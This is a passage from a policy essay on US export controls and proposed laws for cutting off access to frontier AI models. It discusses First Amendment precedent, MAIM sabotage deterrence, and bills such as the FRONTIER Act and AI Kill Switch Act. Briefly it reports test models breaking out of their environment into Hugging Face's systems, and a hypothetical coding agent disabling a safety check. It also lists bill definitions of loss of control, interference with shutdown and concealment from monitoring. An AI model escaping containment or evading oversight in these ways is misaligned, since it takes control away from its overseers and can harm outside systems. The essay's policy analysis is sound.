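Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought most people wanted encryption code to encrypt their messages, not to read the code, so exporting it was closer to supplying a tool than to speaking.

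The majority emphasised that their ruling was narrow. They wrote that much software is not expressive, and gave no opinion on the object code that computers run. Model weights resemble object code more than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and understand what they mean. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights. But Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game could violate the rights of players.

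The ruling is not a binding precedent either, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then loosened its rules, and in 2003 a judge dismissed Bernstein's remaining claims and told him to return if the government made a "concrete threat".

Other courts have accepted part of the panel's reasoning. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. A third did so in 2001, but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could make the same argument about a model that writes working exploits, though not easily about the same model's essays on history.

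*Bernstein* is therefore weak support for a right to publish weights, and it does not directly address a chatbot's answers. Its criticism of unlimited official discretion is more useful to opponents of the June order. The panel also rejected the idea that an export rule avoids the First Amendment merely because the audience is foreign, since cutting off that audience still burdens an American speaker.

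### Filters that a government helped to set

Officials can also influence what a model writes without banning it. SpeechMap, a project that measures which requests AI models refuse, objects in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated in private before Fable 5 returned with stricter cyber filters. Anthropic can no longer loosen those filters freely, and users cannot tell which limits the company chose and which the government wanted. Fable 5's biology filters raise the same doubt, because officials may have made no demands about them or may have made demands that the existing filters already met.

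SpeechMap does not claim that anyone set out to censor opinions, and its early tests found changes in only a small fraction of responses. Users can still write whatever they like without Fable 5's help. SpeechMap replies that refusals still burden speech, because people increasingly write with AI and topics it avoids take more effort to write about. So far there is little evidence of lost speech, but the complaint about secrecy is sound. Anyone can find out what a filter blocks by testing it, so publishing the government's demands would give attackers little help.

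### People who lose the whole tool

Few people who use Fable 5 want to hack anything. A clinic in Kenya might use it to translate leaflets, summarise research and fix its booking system. If the United States bars foreigners from using the model because of its hacking capabilities, the clinic loses all of these uses. The loss may be worse in poorer countries, where translators and programmers are scarcer.

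RUSI warns that restrictions will widen the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without, and push developing economies towards other suppliers. Some countries are already building on open models. Singapore's national programme uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Latin American countries have their own project, Latam-GPT. These models can do much of the clinic's work, though they may be worse at the harder tasks.

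Chatham House argues that shutting out safety institutes outside the United States weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a global crisis. RUSI adds that there is no agreed definition of adequate access, even for independent testers whom developers want to help. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" but does not define it.

The obvious alternative is to block dangerous uses without cutting off users. Anthropic does this with the public version of Fable 5, which returned worldwide with its filters. Filters can also affect harmless questions. According to SpeechMap, reporters at The Verge and NBC News found that the original filters sent even "what are mitochondria" to a weaker model. But a student who gets a weaker model's answer is still much better off than one who gets no answer.

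The exclusion objection is therefore very strong against a nationality ban on a general-purpose model. It is weaker against the vetted list for Mythos 5, because people outside the list can still use Fable 5 for most ordinary work. The clinic also benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, even if the clinic has no access to Mythos. Safety researchers have a better claim to access, since they need to use the model to test it and are few enough to vet.

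### What the state keeps for itself

A government that withholds a hacking tool from others may keep using it itself. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The agency that decides which models need early review thus has an interest in using their capabilities. Previews could show the NSA new ways into other countries' networks before anyone there can fix the flaws. The same capabilities could help with surveillance at home, and exclusive control of AI could make a coup easier.

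Bruce Schneier argued in 2014 that the NSA should generally help fix the software flaws it finds instead of keeping them for spying, because a secret flaw leaves Americans exposed too. Intelligence agencies reply that they need some secret flaws to watch hostile states, and that others rarely find the same ones. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 secret flaws by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, gave this reply some support by estimating that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of them in a year.

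At that rate, a flaw has a 75 per cent chance of staying secret for five years (0.943⁵ ≈ 0.75). If powerful models raised the rate to a hypothetical 50 per cent a year, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent. Keeping flaws secret would then expose Americans to more risk while giving the NSA a shorter advantage. A government that believes rivals will soon have models like Mythos should therefore repair more of the flaws it finds.

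A government can use a capability it denies to others without being hypocritical, just as police officers carry weapons that the public may not. According to Transformer, Axios quoted an official as saying that Fable 5 had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems. That is a legitimate defensive purpose. But police forces normally have rules about when officers may shoot, whereas the directive of 5 June told agencies to drop suppliers that set limits on government use. The objection holds as long as a government restricts everyone else's use without accepting comparable limits on its own.

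### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals may respond to exclusive possession by racing to catch up. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up work on a Soviet bomb. The American monopoly accelerated a programme that Soviet scientists had already begun during the war.

Sabotage is another possible response. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, extends its warning about a single American project to great powers in general. It argues that no great power would let a rival build AI strong enough to dominate it, and that each would also fear that the rival might lose control of the AI. A threatened state could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its data centres' power supply, or bomb the data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could safely try to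 win alone. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

A simple calculation shows when the threat would matter. Let *q* be the chance that a project gives its owner dominance, *D* the harm a rival would then suffer, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *R* the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if:

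*s* × *q* × *D* > *R*

| Project (invented values, with *s* = 0.6, *D* = 100 and *R* = 20) | *q* | Expected benefit of sabotage | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret project close to superhuman AI | 0.5 | 30 | Yes |
| A strong hacking model that others can match within months | 0.05 | 3 | No |

The threat deters only if the first project's owner expects an attack and would rather stop than be attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to make clear what they would attack and why, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

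Critics doubt that states could judge *q* or *s* well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a rival's breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The comparison is loose because nuclear deterrence mainly threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to strike first, against a project that may never succeed. The target might also have copied its weights elsewhere or be able to retrain the model within months, which would reduce *s*.

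Defenders of MAIM can answer that states sabotage dangerous projects anyway, as the United States and Israel reportedly did with the Stuxnet computer worm at an Iranian uranium plant. Agreed warnings might make such attacks less likely to start a war. This is a fair reply, but Stuxnet shows only that sabotage is possible, since Iran kept enriching uranium after the worm destroyed centrifuges.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to keep dangerous capabilities, chips and weights away from terrorists, but they warn against a bid for monopoly. Their argument gives little reason to release Mythos 5, which nobody expects to decide a war by itself, and a stronger reason to avoid a secret national project. Foreign experts can test a public model and see its limits. If a government hides its best system, rivals have to guess how capable it is, and frightened rivals may overestimate it.

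### The case that the controls are too weak

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, think that restricting who can use AI does not address the main danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers do not know how to give a superhuman AI safe goals, and that such an AI would probably kill everyone, no matter who owned it. They want an international ban on building one, with monitoring of even small clusters of advanced chips.

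From this point of view, the June order did very little. It stopped foreigners from using two models but left Anthropic with the weights and free to train a successor. Chatham House makes a milder version of the same criticism, pointing out that controls just before release do not slow development. Mark and Scher consider a system in which developers would need government approval before training a model and again before giving anyone access to it.

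A ban would have drawbacks too. If the United States had stopped Anthropic from building Mythos Preview, Mozilla could not have used it to repair Firefox, and another developer would probably have built a similar model within months. A ban by one country could let another take the lead, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty. According to Chatham House, in June Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause, but the Trump administration finds the idea unacceptable. Any treaty would need a way to detect secret training, which gets harder as better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

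Whether the objection succeeds depends on the kind of danger. Models like Mythos 5 are dangerous mainly because people might misuse them, and vetting users reduces some of that risk while still letting defenders benefit. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do harm before it has any customers, as OpenAI's test models did on a small scale when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. To reduce that risk, a government would have to inspect how developers train and test their models, and be willing to halt development before a model is ready for release.

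## What rules could limit the power to cut off access?

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, his letter set no end date and no criteria for getting a licence. Many critics of the order accept that a government sometimes needs to stop a dangerous model, but they want officials to prove the danger and someone else to check the proof.

Anthropic had asked for such a power two days before it received the letter. In an essay on 10 June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. In its accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways to design the power. Four other proposals followed:

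- On 9 July Chavez, a former Google Cloud policy executive, proposed rules for when the United States may cut off an ally.
- On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress.
- On the same day Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.
- On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

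| | Anthropic's framework | Chavez's rules | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Specific reasons, such as theft of weights or a serious security breach | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
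| Who decides | An agency or a court | The US government | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Proof | One of four listed violations | A stated legal authority and a permitted reason | A written finding, or a preliminary one for the first 45 days | A determination that the incident occurred | Commerce's own case |
| Narrowness | Cuts existing access only in extreme cases | The narrowest form that meets the concern | Must state the restrictions and how to end them | Proportionate to the incident | The court weighs the harm of blocking |
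| Notice | Not specified | Yes, with a chance to fix the problem, except in emergencies | Yes, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | The developer tells users where practicable | Through the court case |
| Appeal | Fast court review | Review by an unnamed body | A hearing, then the courts | The Secretary, then an appeals court | The decision is already a court's |
| Essential services | Not specified | Must keep running | Not in the sponsors' summary | Regulators must consider the risk to them | The court weighs harm to users |

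### What the government would have to show

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An emergency order also requires the risk to be "present or impending".

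That last condition could exclude some very large risks. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people within the next three years. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the bill's threshold, but officials might struggle to show that the attack was impending.

The definition also affects Anthropic's main defence in June, which was that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The bill excludes information that is already publicly accessible, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a website that describes a flaw, but might not be able to cite GPT-5.5's ability to find it. This stops developers from defending each new model by pointing to the previous one, but it could also let officials shut down one model while equally capable models stay online. Anthropic could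 reply that help from a public model is "publicly available", an argument that the bill's definition of weapons assistance seems to allow.

The June framework would let an agency act even when no catastrophe appears imminent. The agency could stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer had not published a required evaluation, or if the independent evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. It could also act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, which would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons.

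That safeguard depends on how good the evaluators are. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license them. Anthropic's October draft would let them certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

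### Acting only after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give an order only after a "covered incident" outside testing. Covered incidents are loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. The list does not include a jailbreak that testers report before anyone is hurt, so the bill would probably have given the Secretary no basis for an order in June.

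This trigger may come too late for a model that can do its worst damage in one attack. Parts of it are also very broad. Loss of control includes any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, however little harm results. A coding agent that switched off a safety check to finish its task could qualify.

The exception for testing is also hard to apply. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The bill defines red-teaming, testing that simulates attacks, as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment turned out not to be controlled. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", so lawyers could argue either way about whether it applies here.

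The bill would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, restrict or stop their models, so the company would still carry out any restriction itself. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations. A company just above the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day, so a daily penalty of $20 million would be ruinous. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The June framework avoids this problem by tying penalties to global revenue, and the FRONTIER Act makes wilful violations of an emergency order a crime.

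### Order first or court first

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

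Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The draft would also bar any other federal agency or official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

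Which approach is better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model online, and *C* the daily cost of switching off a safe one. Waiting for a court costs *p* × *H* a day on average, and acting first costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. The government should therefore act first if:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

With invented values of $20 million for *C* and $500 million for *H*, it should act first if the chance of real danger is above about 4 per cent. If *H* is only $10 million, it should wait unless the chance is above 67 per cent. A faster court reduces the loss either way but does not change which choice is better.

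Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft tells the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it online. A sensible judge would consider both, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left out the second on purpose.

Hashim accepts that the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's. He sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. After the events of June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. But that does not explain why the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds, or why it would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators.

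The draft is weaker than what Anthropic asked for four months earlier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a blocking power "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". It also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. That framework included enforcement through the courts as one option, with temporary measures possible in an emergency.

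In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". Cimino said that the draft left out some things the company wanted, and that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

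### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House record shows that the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was introduced on 23 July, and there is no public sign of a vote on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft.

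In September Semafor described a Senate bill as the only viable option before 2027. Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, wrote the bill but had not released its text. Newsquawk (2026), relaying a report by Punchbowl, later said that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

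### Keeping hospitals running

Most of these designs protect the developer better than its customers. A developer can request a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, but a hospital whose booking system runs on the model would have to rely on the developer to request one.

Chavez's rules would protect customers that are allies or trusted partners and keep their own security commitments. The United States could cut one off only for reasons such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military use, or stealing model weights. In ordinary cases, it would have to warn the partner, name its legal authority, and give the partner time to fix the problem. It would also have to try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover. Even in a full cut-off, systems that support health care and other essential public services would keep running.

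The US government has made such exceptions before. Chavez notes that when the government banned the Russian security company Kaspersky, it let American users receive updates for a time, and that it licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks working. No rule required officials to make either exception.

An exception for hospitals would need to be prepared before an order to cut off access. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, but it can check organisations, as it did for Lutnick's list of approved users. If it had a list of essential services ready, it could keep them connected within hours of an order. The exception would give criminals more reason to steal a hospital's account, so it should cover ordinary work such as translation and records, but not tools for writing exploits.

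The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This would reduce *C*, the harm from a mistaken shutdown, and so make it easier to justify acting before a court has ruled.

### Why a promise is hard to believe

The simplest protection for an ally would be an American promise not to cut it off. Chavez describes the weakness of such a promise as "permanent power, temporary restraint". The power comes from sanctions and export-control laws that only Congress can repeal, while a president can cancel an executive promise at any time. Chavez gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required leading developers to report their safety tests to officials. President Trump cancelled it on the day he returned to power, and in June 2026 he introduced the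 voluntary preview in its place.

A European hospital group might be deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract for an American AI service. If an executive promise not to cut off access has a 10 per cent chance of being withdrawn each year, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting the contract (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If Congress had written the promise into law and the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the chance would be 82 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why a promise that looks safe this year may give little assurance to someone making a long investment.

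A government will also be most tempted to break its promise in a crisis, when it would gain the most from cutting off access. Other partners will trust the government less if it does, and Chavez argues that they will lose more trust if the commitment was public and repeated. But a president who believes that lives are at stake may accept that loss of trust, and one who wants to punish an ally may not care about it.

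### The "ironclad" promise to the United Arab Emirates

The closest thing to a supply guarantee in American AI policy is a promise to the United Arab Emirates. The two governments have an AI partnership with security standards, audits and joint oversight, and Chavez reports that the Trump administration promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as it follows the security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad" after a working group met in spring 2026.

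Washington's promise concerned chips, so the June order on models did not break it. Lutnick's order required a licence for every destination, and users in Dubai lost access to Fable 5 along with users in Paris, at most a few months after officials had used that word.

The promise also allows for delay. The governments announced their partnership in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not approve advanced chips for G42, the leading Emirati AI company, until that November. A supplier that issues licences in batches can slow them down without announcing a cut-off. And if the US government alone judges whether the UAE has met the security terms, it can stop supply and still say it kept its promise.

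The UAE's best protection is the chips it has already received. The United States normally cannot switch those off, so the UAE relies a little less on the promise with each delivery. Users of Fable 5 don't accumulate anything they could keep using if their access were cut off.

### Nuclear fuel banks

Buyers of nuclear fuel have also worried for decades that suppliers could cut them off. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium to India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that ended nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to international inspection. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. Chavez wants Congress to write assurances into law because a law is harder to undo than an executive order, but Tarapur shows that a later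 Congress can still undo such assurances.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, keeps a bank of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to load one large reactor. The agency owns the fuel, so the bank does not rely on a supplier's promise. Donors, including the United States and the investor Warren Buffett, gave $150 million for it, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for exceptional reasons and it cannot find another seller. The country must have placed all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and the agency must have found no diversion of that material.

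The agency's director general applies these conditions, so the original supplier cannot veto a sale because it dislikes the buyer's foreign policy. In 2011 the IAEA's board approved a similar British proposal, under which a supplier government would agree in advance to allow exports and the IAEA would judge whether the buyer had kept its commitments. An agreement like this for AI could let an outside body decide whether an ally had met American security terms.

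A bank of AI models would be harder to run than a bank of uranium. Reactors use up their fuel, and low-enriched uranium cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. Model weights are never used up, and thieves can copy them. A bank could therefore hold only models whose theft would be tolerable, such as an older model with modest hacking ability. Such a model would still be good enough for much of a hospital's work.

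A cutoff of AI access can also take effect faster than a cutoff of reactor fuel. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, so its operator has time to apply to the IAEA. An AI service can stop within hours, so its users would need to install and test the substitute beforehand.

Microsoft has taken a small step in this direction. According to Chavez, it has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if an order forced the company to cut off service. But American export rules can still apply to American technology abroad, so partners would be safer if Washington agreed in advance to let them use the copy.

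### The June order under two of the designs

Chavez's rules would have narrowed the order for allies, whichever account of the jailbreak is accurate. The risk of use by Russian military intelligence is a reason to cut off the accounts involved, but a hospital in Japan had done nothing on his list. The jailbreak might count as a serious security breach. Only Anthropic could repair it, however, so a warning would mainly have given allied users time to move their work elsewhere.

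Even if the order had spared allies by nationality, Anthropic might still have switched off both models for everyone. Chavez also allows for limits on particular uses, which would have worked better. Commerce could have told Anthropic to send all requests about finding or exploiting flaws to an older model until it had built a better filter. Some harmless programming requests would have gone to the weaker model too, but a clinic could have kept translating its leaflets.

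The result under the FRONTIER Act depends much more on the facts. If the jailbreak gave every user the hacking ability of Mythos 5, Lutnick could have argued that a billion-dollar attack was impending and issued a provisional order against Fable 5 the same day. He would have had to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, which four members of Congress were still asking about a week later. If officials believed Anthropic had time to repair the flaw, they would also have had to let it try, which could have delayed the order by days. The 45-day limit would have made no difference, since the controls ended after about two and a half weeks.

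An order against Mythos 5 would have needed its own justification, because the model's vetted users did not need a jailbreak. Lutnick would have struggled to show that those users posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would probably have kept Mythos 5 online. If Anthropic's account is accurate, he would have had no basis for an order against Fable 5 either, and the company could have challenged such an order at a hearing where he had to prove his case.

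But the bill might not have applied to Lutnick's letter. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", and the grounds for his letter were military intelligence and emerging technologies. Unless Congress also limits the use of export-control law against models that are already running, a future Commerce Secretary could send the same letter.
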